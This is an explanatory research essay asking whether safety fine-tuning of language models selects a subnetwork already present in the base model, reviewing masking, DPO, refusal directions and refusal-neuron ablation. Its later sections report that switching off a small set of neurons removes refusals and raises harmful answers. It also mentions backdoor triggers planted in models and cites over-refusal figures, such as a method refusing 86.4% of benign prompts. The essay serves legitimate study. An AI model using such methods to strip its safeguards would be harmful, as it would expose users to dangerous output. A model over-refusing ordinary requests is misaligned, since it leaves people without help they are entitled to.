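# Does safety fine-tuning select a subnetwork of what a model already learned?

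## What safety fine-tuning is, and four descriptions of what it does

Safety fine-tuning trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. It follows pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. By then the model can already write code, explain chemistry and imitate most styles found on the web. Safety fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, but researchers disagree about what it changes inside the model.

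One view is that safety fine-tuning creates very little and merely selects a part of the network that already responds acceptably after pretraining. This part is called a subnetwork. It consists of the weights or neurons that stay on when a mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, switches the others off. The view is plausible because, in some experiments, applying a mask was enough to make a network perform new tasks while its weights stayed frozen. The other views are that safety fine-tuning blocks access to abilities without changing them, that it determines which of many characters the model writes as, or that it reorganises the network.

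### How a base model becomes an aligned one

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations) to make the actual next token more probable across a huge collection of text. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or part of a forum thread. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Much of the later work followed the remedy they tried on OpenAI's GPT-3.

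It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): people write good answers, and the model trains to predict those answers token by token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare several answers to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of that last step as

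maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, so β sets the price of drifting away from the starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the reward model. It works straight from pairs of answers, a preferred y_w and a rejected y_l, and minimises

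−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one does. For safety training the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal. In the recipe of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model in training supplies both halves: it samples three answers to each harmful prompt, and where these include a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the two become a pair. Training of that kind works on refusals the model could already produce.

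Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can carry out any of these methods while training far fewer numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product BA still generally changes every entry of the matrix, so a low-rank update is usually not sparse. The small number of trainable numbers in a LoRA run is therefore no evidence that safety is located in few weights.

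Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how a recent pipeline divides training between building the base model and fine-tuning it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and that for the 32-billion-parameter model, all the stages that build the base took about 47 days, compared with about 9 for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning together. Safety is a small share of those 9 days. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, reports a total of 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token middle stage before the base model was finished. A modern base model such as this one has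 therefore already been trained on text that resembles an assistant's responses, which makes it harder to determine what "pretraining alone" teaches.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of training, using another language model to judge whether its answers gave real help towards a harmful goal. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the base model gave such help in 39.0% of its answers, the model after SFT in 3.0%, and the final Instruct model in 3.9%. DPO raised the rate, and reinforcement learning then brought it partly back down. Almost all of the improvement therefore came during SFT, which trains the model to imitate good answers. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because off-topic answers also counted as harmless.

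### Safe behaviour depends on the input

A model that refused everything would score zero, the best possible score, on a test like SORRY-Bench, but it would be useless. Refusal has to depend on the request, and often on a combination of words in it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives three example requests: to design a bomb, to design a cycle, and to provide the history of bombs. Only the first is unsafe, but "design" and "bomb" each also appear in a harmless request. However safety training changes a network, the result must include some computation that combines the task with its object.

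Failures in this respect are common enough to affect how results should be read. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of aligning the base model Llama-3-8B. One method, which updates only neurons that an earlier method had marked as safety-related, reduced harmful output to 0% on two standard tests. However, the resulting model refused 86.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive caution, compared with 0.8% for the base model. Its score on school mathematics problems also fell from 50.3% to 31.5%. That model is not aligned by any sensible definition, but an experiment that reports only refusals of harmful requests cannot distinguish it from an aligned one. Training objectives can guard against this failure. For example, Latif and colleagues rewarded both refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones, and gave no reward for a missing answer.

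### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The layers then add to that vector in turn, and they communicate through the running sum, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds information from earlier tokens' vectors to the current token's vector, so information about "design" and "bomb" can be combined in one vector. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which sit between the attention layers, process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token, and a standard function converts the scores into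 probabilities.

Many claims about where safety lies concern MLP neurons. In current models an MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_down [ φ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) ]

where h is the incoming vector, φ is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron, in the usual sense, is one entry of the list in square brackets. Its value depends on h, and the neuron adds its own column of W_down, scaled by that value, to the running vector. Yu and colleagues count more finely and treat each row of each of the three matrices as a unit, so neuron counts from different papers do not always compare like with like.

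### Four formulas

Write f(x; W) for the output of a network with weights W on a prompt x.

The subnetwork view describes the aligned model as f(x; m⊙W), where m is a binary mask that keeps some of the pretrained weights W and sets the rest to zero. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) used this form in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They trained a score for each pretrained weight and kept the weights whose scores passed a threshold, leaving their values unchanged. Ordinary safety training (SFT, RLHF and DPO) instead adjusts the weights' values and sets practically none of them to zero. The formula is therefore literally false of every model trained this way, so the claim has to be that the aligned model behaves like some masked version of its base.

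On the gate view the old computation runs on untouched and a new component decides whether its result gets out:

(1 − s(x)) · f(x; W) + s(x) · refusal

with s(x) equal to 1 on prompts that the gate flags and 0 otherwise. *HyperSafe* (2026) builds a gate in the plainest sense, a small network that reads the activations of a frozen language model and classifies the prompt. The claim about safety training is that it grows something similar inside the weights. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, state a more general version, in which fine-tuning turns a capability f into g∘f: the model computes f as before and then applies a small transformation g, which they call a wrapper. They count a capability as present if a simple linear readout at some layer recovers its result, whether or not the model ever prints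 it.

The third formula concerns outputs only. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible solution to the RLHF objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.1, a refusal earns one unit more reward than compliance, and β is 0.25. The odds of refusal then rise by a factor of e⁴, about 55, and its probability goes from 0.1 to about 0.86. The character view is a special case. If a base model's output is a mixture of the texts that many characters would write, Σₖ p(k|x) · p(y|x, k), then safety training could leave every character as it was and shift the weights p(k|x) towards a helpful and careful one.

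The most general formula is f(x; W + Δ), where Δ can be any change to the weights. It covers everything that ordinary fine-tuning can do, and anyone with both sets of weights can compute Δ by subtraction. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, a method that defines where safety lies as the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. That difference also contains whatever the model learned about following instructions.

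The formulas are mostly compatible as algebra. Applying a mask m to the weights W is the same as adding the change Δ = −(1−m)⊙W. Any new set of output probabilities is a reweighting of the old one under some reward, as long as the old model gave every answer a non-zero probability, as transformers do. The descriptions conflict only when their defenders add further claims: that the mask picks out a part that already behaved safely, that the gate is small and the rest of the model is intact, that the reward is simple and favours answers that were already fairly likely under the base model, or that Δ changes which components do which jobs.

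### A unit with three weights

A single unit with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 adds up its weighted inputs, so it outputs 1.5 when all three inputs are 1. A mask can keep or drop each weight, which gives eight combinations. With the same inputs, their outputs are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, so no mask produces 3. A sparse update can produce 3 by changing only the last weight, from 0.5 to 2, and keeping all three switched on.

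The example somewhat overstates the advantage of a sparse update over a mask. Thirty weights have more than a billion subsets, and a large network has so many possible masks that some may come close to almost any target. Still, a mask can only recombine values left from pretraining, whereas a sparse update can introduce new ones.

Papers blur the difference between selecting a subnetwork and making a sparse update because both use a mask of zeros and ones. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of mask M for both. To find a refusal circuit, they compute M·W·h, which zeroes the output of every MLP neuron outside the selection. To align the model, they train W + M·B·A, which keeps all neurons active but changes only the selected rows of W. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) instead uses a mask to freeze coefficients important for safety during later training.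 A finding that safety training needs to change only 1% of the weights shows that a sparse update is enough, but not whether the base model contained a safe subnetwork.

In a gated version of the three-weight unit, an output of 1.5 represents compliance and 0 represents refusal. A detector sets the output to 0 whenever a flag is up. Harmless inputs still produce 1.5, and flagged inputs would too if the detector were removed. A mask on the three original weights cannot reproduce this behavior, because the original unit's inputs are all 1 whether or not the flag is up.

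But suppose pretraining had also connected the flag to the unit through two routes, with weights −1.5 and +1.5, which cancel so that the flag has no effect. If a mask removes the +1.5 route, the unit outputs 0 on flagged inputs and 1.5 on the rest. The mask is fixed, but the unit's output now depends on the input, because pretraining had already built a gate and the mask removed the connection that cancelled it. The subnetwork view of safety is right only if real models resemble this second unit, with the detection of harm and its link to refusal already in place before fine-tuning.

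### What each description predicts

| Description | Where the change lies | What it costs to undo | What the base model can already do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, f(x; m⊙W) | In which weights count; those that stay on keep their old values | Little: switch the rest back on | Refuse and comply in the right places, using part of its own network |
| Gate on frozen computation | In a small component that detects harm and redirects the output | Little: disable the component or get past it | Everything harmful it will later refuse; the detector may be new |
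| Reweighting of outputs | In the probabilities of answers or characters; no fixed place in the weights | Little, as long as the old answers stay fairly probable | Write safe and unsafe answers alike, in the voice of many characters |
| Reorganisation, W + Δ | Across many components and the connections between them | A great deal: training comparable to learning the old behaviour afresh | Supply materials, but no finished safe behaviour |

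Researchers have run the most experiments on the middle column, but it does the least to distinguish the four descriptions, because three of them imply that safety is easy to remove. Judging what counts as easy requires a comparison, and Jain, Kirk and colleagues supplied a good one in 2023. They retrained a fine-tuned model towards its old behaviour and compared it with a control that never had the ability. If the old behaviour returns within a few steps while the control needs many, fine-tuning had mostly left the ability in place. Such a result is evidence against deep reorganisation, but it does little to decide between a gate and a mask, since both leave the old weights available.

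The subnetwork and gate descriptions have different implications for the base model. If safety training selects a subnetwork, it should be possible to find the safe behaviour, including its dependence on the request, in the base model with every weight frozen at its pretrained value. The gate description requires only that the base model have the harmful abilities, since fine-tuning could have created the detector, or the link from detection to refusal, from scratch.

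## Masks that make frozen networks perform new tasks

For a long time engineers used masks mainly to shrink networks, removing the weights that contributed least and accepting slightly worse performance on the same task. From 2018 on, several groups trained masks to make a network perform new tasks while all its weights stayed fixed. Their motive was mostly storage. Fine-tuning a network separately for fifty tasks means storing fifty full copies, whereas masking requires one copy and a mask for each task, at one bit per weight.

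### Learning a mask by gradient descent

A large network has far too many possible masks for anyone to find a good one by trial and error. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, used a method that much later work shares. Every weight w gets a score s, which is an ordinary real number. The mask entry m is 1 if the score reaches a fixed threshold and 0 if it does not, and the network computes with m·w in place of w. Training runs examples through the masked network, measures the error E, and works backwards to find how E would change with each mask entry. For a weight that carries an input x into a unit with output y, the answer is

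∂E/∂m = ∂E/∂y · w · x

The score itself is harder to adjust. It affects the error only through the threshold, and a threshold function is flat everywhere except where it jumps, so the true gradient for the score is zero and training would never change it. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by ignoring the threshold during the backward pass and using the gradient for m as the gradient for s. The size of the resulting step is somewhat arbitrary, but its direction is right. Mancini, Ricci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Boosting Binary Masks for Multi-Domain Learning through Affine Transformations* that m can only rise when s rises, so an update to s moves m the right way if it moves m at all.

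The earlier unit, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, outputs 1.5 when all its inputs are 1. Mallya and colleagues start every score at 0.01 and set the threshold at 0.005, so all three weights are on at first. If the error falls by one for each unit the output rises, and the step size is 0.001, each update adds 0.002 to the first score, subtracts 0.001 from the second and adds 0.0005 to the third. After six updates the second score is 0.004, so the weight of −1 is turned off and the output rises to 2.5. If that is too high, the gradient changes sign and the next update raises the second score back to the threshold. A weight that is off can return because its score's gradient does not depend on whether the weight is on.

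After training, only the mask's zeros and ones need to be stored for each task. A weight usually takes 32 bits and its mask entry takes one, so each new task adds about 3% to the size of the network. Masking saves more in storage than in training, because training must still learn one score for every weight to be masked.

### Masks over pretrained networks

Mallya and colleagues began with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, and learned one mask for each of five new tasks. They also trained a new output layer for each task in the ordinary way. To separate the mask's effect from the output layer's, they also tested a new output layer without a mask. The first three columns of numbers are error rates.

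| Task | New output layer only | Output layer and mask | Separate fine-tuned network | Weights the mask switches off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 36.5% | 21.0% | 21.3% | 14.1% |
| Car models | 54.7% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Flower species | 20.0% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| Painters | 49.5% | 29.9% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 58.5% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 27.2% |

The masks performed almost identically to full fine-tuning. One network with five masks took up 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. Tasks that resembled ImageNet needed few changes, mostly in the later layers. Paintings also required some changes in the early layers, which respond to simple visual features.

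Two years later, Zhao and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three small text models of the time, on eleven tasks ranging from tagging parts of speech to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also masked the output layer, which had random weights, so training changed no weights. Masked BERT came within 0.7 points of fully fine-tuned BERT on every task and sometimes beat it. RoBERTa, the strongest of the three, did worse with a mask than with fine-tuning on all eleven tasks, by less than two points on ten of them and by nine on the other (69.2% against 78.2%), a sentence-comparison task with only about 2,500 training examples. Combining four masks over one BERT required 474 MB, compared with 1,752 MB for four fine-tuned BERT models.

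Results also depended on how many weights the mask turned off at the start. Zhao and colleagues got reasonable results when it began with 3 to 10% of the weights off. Starting with 95% off discarded most of what the model had learned in pretraining, and performance was poor.

### Masks over random weights

Mallya and colleagues tested whether masks depend on useful parts that the network learned in pretraining. They trained masks over a ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, with random weights instead of pretrained ones. Error rose from 5.2% to 71.2% on flowers and from 10.4% to 77.8% on cars. Pretraining clearly helped, although even these results were far better than guessing among a hundred or more categories.

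Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues soon got much better results with random weights in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). In each layer, they kept the weights with the top k per cent of scores, rather than those above a fixed threshold. They trained only the scores and left every weight at its random value, including those in the first and last layers. In a wide ResNet-50 with random weights, they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet and had fewer weights. On a smaller image dataset, subnetworks of random networks came closer to trained networks as the networks grew wider and deeper, and eventually performed just as well.

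Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. S doubles with every weight added, so this chance shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. The argument treats subnetworks as independent, even though they share most of their weights. However, mathematicians have since proved versions of the claim for sufficiently large networks.

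Random weights also save storage, because a program can regenerate them from the random seed. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, used this to learn long series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. They split ImageNet into 100 tasks with ten categories each and learned a mask for each task over one random ResNet-50. Average accuracy was 89.6% with 195 MB of storage, against 92.6% for separately trained networks that needed 10,223 MB. Sparser masks reached 86.4% in 65.5 MB, less than a single trained ResNet-50 occupies. All the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, so learning a mask meant selecting little more than a pattern of connections.

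The same team also had the program work out which mask to use. It averages all the masks, runs the input through the network with that average applied, and calculates for each mask how the uncertainty of the output would change if that mask had slightly more weight. It then picks the mask that would reduce uncertainty fastest. This worked for 2,500 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a different way, and a single image was enough to identify the task. Wortsman and colleagues had less success with harder and less uniform tasks, where a mask could give confident outputs for inputs that belonged to another task. Each mask was fixed, and a procedure outside the network chose among them based on the input.

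### Where switching weights off was not enough

Mallya and colleagues found that masks did worse than fine-tuning on deeper pretrained networks, typically by about two points and by more on paintings. With ResNet-50, the error in identifying painters was 28.7% with a mask and 24.4% after fine-tuning. They suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step between layers that rescales activations using stored averages. Removing weights changes the size of the activations, so the stored values no longer fit. Retraining these values for each task cut the error to 25.9%, closing more than half of the gap, and added about 1 MB for the two tasks they tried.

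Mancini and colleagues went further and let the mask do more than remove weights. In their version each layer computes with

k₀W + k₁ + k₂M + k₃(W⊙M)

where M is the mask and the four k's are single numbers, most of them learned for each task. A pure mask is the special case in which k₃ is 1 and the others are 0. With ResNet-50 and retrained normalisation values, pure masks reached 95.2% on flowers and 74.1% on painters. The extended formula reached 96.7% and 75.3%, and separate fine-tuned networks 96.6% and 75.6%. All six tasks together took up 1.17 times the space of one network.

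Most of the improvement came from the term k₂M, which adds the same constant to every weight the mask marks. Without it, accuracy on flowers dropped to 91.0%, while the term that switches weights off contributed little. The file for each task still consists almost entirely of zeros and ones, but these now mark which weights receive a new value. The method is therefore closer to a sparse update than to a pure mask, so its success is evidence that weight changes needing little storage can work, but only weak evidence for selection.

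### Turning weights down, and choosing a mask for each token

In December 2025, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, applied masks to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They froze the language model and the small network that feeds it image information, and replaced the threshold with a smooth function, so that each weight w becomes

σ(s/T) · w

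where T controls how sharply σ rises from 0 to 1. This "soft mask" can turn a weight down by any amount but cannot enlarge it or change its sign. The three-weight unit could then produce any output between −1 and 2.5, though still not 3. A soft mask is not a mask in the strict sense, since it gives most weights new values, and storing it takes a full number per weight instead of a bit.

Soft masks over both attention and MLP weights beat full fine-tuning on all six benchmarks, usually by one or two points, in four language models with 0.5 to 2.7 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model also did better with masks, answering 66.5% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about everyday photographs, compared with 65.6% after full fine-tuning. These results may slightly overstate the masks' advantage, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have chosen the soft mask's settings by its score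 on one of the six benchmarks.

They also trained ordinary masks of zeros and ones, and the best of these removed only 0.05% to 3% of the weights, depending on the model. In the smallest model, switching off one weight in 2,000 raised accuracy on GQA from 5.7% to 59.1%, while switching off twice as many raised it to only 53.0%. The starting score of 5.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong form as well as wrong answers, so the mask may have worked partly by making the model respond in the expected way. That would make the result more relevant to safety training, which also has to change how a model responds more than what it knows.

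The masks described so far stay the same for every input within a task. In *MASKerade*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (October 2026) learned four masks for every second MLP layer of a vision-language model and let the model switch between them from one token to the next. A small added component, the router, uses the token's current vector to assign each mask a probability. The layer runs under the two most probable masks, and the model combines the two outputs in proportion to the masks' probabilities. The language model's pretrained weights stay frozen, and training changes only the mask scores and the routers. But the routers are new weights that act much like a gate, so the design is a hybrid of a mask and a gate.

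With Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the four routed masks scored 62.0% on GQA, compared with 58.4% for ordinary training of the dense model and 56.5% for a single learned mask. The single mask also scored lower than ordinary training on the other four benchmarks, but with Gemma3, a model with about 1 billion parameters, it scored higher on three of the five. Every mask in these experiments had to switch off exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that suits Nvidia's chips. The best masks of 2025 removed 3% of the weights or less, so having to remove half probably explains some of the single mask's shortfall.

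Having the trained masks mattered more than which one the router chose. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained routers with random ones, accuracy on GQA fell only from 62.0% to 59.3%, still far above the model's 26.0% before any of this training. The four masks were also similar, with an overlap of about 0.59 between any two, compared with about 0.33 for random masks of the same density. Some of this overlap arose because training started all four masks from the largest weights.

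### From a working mask to ordinary fine-tuning

These experiments show that a mask can be enough to make a frozen network perform a new task, in networks from simple image classifiers to language models with around 30 billion parameters. Researchers have since trained masks for refusal and for personas. The experiments don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning also selects parts of the existing network, because training could do nothing else while the weights were frozen.

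Zhao and colleagues came closest to showing that masking and fine-tuning are equivalent, because they compared the resulting models on more than test scores. After training on one set of film reviews, both models transferred to another set with almost the same accuracy, 84.8% for the masked model and 85.3% for the fine-tuned one, and both failed on tweets. Accuracy also stayed nearly constant as the weights were moved in a straight line from the fine-tuned model to the masked one, which suggests that the two methods reach solutions in the same region. But two models trained on the same examples from the same starting point could easily behave alike for that reason alone, even if training changed them differently inside.

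Zhao and colleagues also found that different random starting points led to different masks that worked equally well, and that even similar tasks produced dissimilar masks. If many subnetworks of BERT can do the same job, finding one of them does not show which, if any, fine-tuning relies on. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiments on the two smaller models and let training change the shared weights as well as the masks, scores rose in 19 of 20 comparisons. For a single mask on Qwen3, accuracy on GQA rose from 56.5% with the weights frozen to 60.7% with them unfrozen.

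## The case that safety training selects a subnetwork the base model already has

According to the subnetwork view, part of the base model already refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and safety training mainly strengthens that part so that it controls the response more often. Several findings support this. Base models refuse many harmful requests and few harmless ones. In some models, the same internal signal controls refusal before and after chat training. Switching off about 1% of the MLP neurons removes the refusals, and training only such neurons makes a model safer than training the same number of random ones.

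### Base models already refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model built on each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals already depended on what the user asked for. The exact rates are less informative, because small changes to the prompt can greatly change a base model's answers. Gemma, for example, mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until Kissane and colleagues changed the markers around the user's turn.

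Kissane and colleagues also tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same means. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models is controlled by the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. They took this direction from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma and added it to the activations of the base versions, which then refused more than 88% of harmful requests and many harmless ones. Removing the direction almost stopped the base models from refusing. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that these two models already used.

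*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) calls this backward transfer, from a trained model to its base, and distinguishes it from forward transfer, from the base to the trained model. The subnetwork view requires both. If chat training only strengthens an existing part, the base model's refusal direction should also control the chat model. In the one forward test that Kissane and colleagues describe, on LLaMA 1 7B, removing the chat model's own direction stopped the chat model from refusing, but removing the base model's direction did not.

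LLaMA 1 7B was an exception in other ways. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat model, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Pushing the base model along its own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, which are responses saying that it does not understand or is unable to help. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat training changed the mechanism of refusal more in this model than in the other two. LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

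### Where a base model learns to refuse

LLaMA 1's web text dates from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, and their pretraining text may contain refusals that ChatGPT wrote. After publishing, Kissane and colleagues learned from a comment by Lawrence Chan that developers also filter pretraining text and add synthetic text to it. Google filtered Gemma 2's text to reduce unsafe content. Such filtering can raise the refusal rate without adding refusals, because removing harmful answers makes refusals a larger share of the text that follows harmful requests. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and mixed in instructions with answers, and commenters suspected that they had done the same for Qwen 1.5.

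Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 and Pythia 12B, an older model with public training text, also refused. In a follow-up check, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user's and the assistant's turns. Adding a short description of a helpful and polite AI assistant raised this to 100%, with no change to the weights. Many of these were incompetent refusals, in which the model said it couldn't help because it didn't know how. People often write this online, so a model could learn to say it without ever seeing a chatbot's answers.

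Olmo 3 offers a better look at a recent base model, because its training text is public as well. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested the 7-billion-parameter base model on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language. It refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Wang and colleagues then supplied the first few tokens of each answer and let the model write the rest:

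| Opening of the answer | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| A full stop, a blank line and "Okay" | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The last row is the strongest evidence so far that a base model can refuse selectively. With every weight frozen and every neuron switched on, Olmo refused most unsafe prompts, almost never gave a harmful answer, and refused few safe prompts. The link from detecting harm to refusing must therefore exist before safety training, at least in this model. But the experiment doesn't specifically support masks, since two or three tokens were enough to bring out the behaviour.

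Olmo's training text may explain why this opening works. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo's pretraining, and after this word the model tends to reason about a request before answering. In one example, it wrote that the question was serious and illegal, then refused. The same opening made two Qwen3 base models refuse less, so the effect depends on what each model was trained on. Wang and colleagues also collected 1,800 of Olmo's pretraining documents containing paragraphs that begin with phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". When an answer opened with an apology, the model's activations became more similar to its activations on these documents.

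Two experiments changed the pretraining text. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular reflections on safety to the text lowered the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a variant, before any fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* found that text about misaligned AI systems makes a model behave worse when the prompt casts it as an AI assistant. A base model can therefore learn to refuse from text that isn't ordinary human writing. Some of the behavior that safety training selects in a recent base model may come from the safety training of earlier models, whose answers ended up in its pretraining text.

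### Refusal from less than 1% of the neurons

Yu and colleagues searched for the neurons behind these refusals in SafeEvo, the study that compared several ways of aligning Llama-3-8B. They learned masks over the MLP layers of frozen versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, leaving attention intact. They trained each mask to keep as few neurons as possible, so that the neurons inside it would produce refusals on their own and the neurons outside it would produce harmful answers to the same prompts. Training used 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, and stopped after 50 updates. Such a short run makes it less likely that the masks taught the networks something entirely new.

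The masks kept between 0.74% and 0.80% of the neurons. On harmful prompts from a different dataset, the three intact models refused 48%, 35% and 16% of the time. All three refused every prompt with only the selected neurons on, and none with only the others on. The sample was probably small, since the appendix mentions 50 prompts, but some of the published rates, such as 35.15%, are impossible with exactly 50.

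A network that refused everything would also score 100%. Yu and colleagues trained the masks on harmful prompts alone, and neither their main results nor their appendix reports how the isolated neurons respond to harmless requests. The training goals don't require the neurons to distinguish between the two, since a stock apology after every prompt would meet those goals. Olmo came close to refusing everything after an apology, rejecting 89% of safe prompts. The result therefore shows that a few neurons, together with the attention layers, can write refusals, but not that they can distinguish when to refuse, as the subnetwork view requires.

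An earlier paper with the same first author shows that a stricter test is possible. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to respond to a hidden trigger, then learned masks for the neurons responsible. On their own, these neurons produced the planted response whenever the trigger was present and almost never without it. For the safety neurons of ordinary chat models, however, the main test again used only harmful prompts. *SafeSeek* also shows that a low attack rate can be misleading. One variant of the method brought the rate down to 0%, but only because the model had collapsed, and it also scored zero on school mathematics.

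SafeEvo's isolated neurons may have a similar problem. In the MLP formula, each entry is the product of a gate row's output and the matching up row's output, so it is nonzero only if the mask keeps both rows. A mask that keeps fewer than one row in a hundred may leave very few nonzero entries in the MLP layers.

Switching the selected neurons off is more informative, because the rest of the model keeps working. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this lowered Llama's refusal rate from 55.3% to zero and raised its rate of harmful answers from 48.4% to 91.2%. Switching off equally many random neurons lowered refusals to 37.7% and left harmful answers almost unchanged, at 49.1%. For Qwen the contrast was weaker:

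| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 61.0% | 32.7% |
| Selected neurons off | 0.6% | 88.7% |
| Random neurons off | 22.6% | 64.2% |

Ablating a random set of neurons removed more than half of Qwen's refusals, which suggests that they were fragile to begin with. Yu and colleagues used only one random set per model, so another set might have had a larger or smaller effect. The Mistral ablation used an instruction-tuned version, so its result is weak evidence about base models. Mask training also rewarded harmful answers from the neurons outside the mask, so the masks may work partly by bringing out compliance, not only by removing refusal.

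### Many circuits, and a moving one

Yu and colleagues repeated the search several times on the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one point in training. Each search found a set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, but the average overlap was only 0.26. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their neurons. Random sets of the same density would have an overlap of about 0.004, so the searches clearly returned to some of the same neurons. Yu and colleagues suggest that these shared neurons may partly serve general language ability.

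Yu and colleagues also tracked the neurons through early safety training on Llama-3-8B. At each checkpoint, they started the search from the previous checkpoint's mask. The overlap between neighbouring masks was 0.98 at first and fell to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The overlap between the base model's mask and later masks was about 0.60. They conclude that safety training gradually changes which neurons produce refusals.

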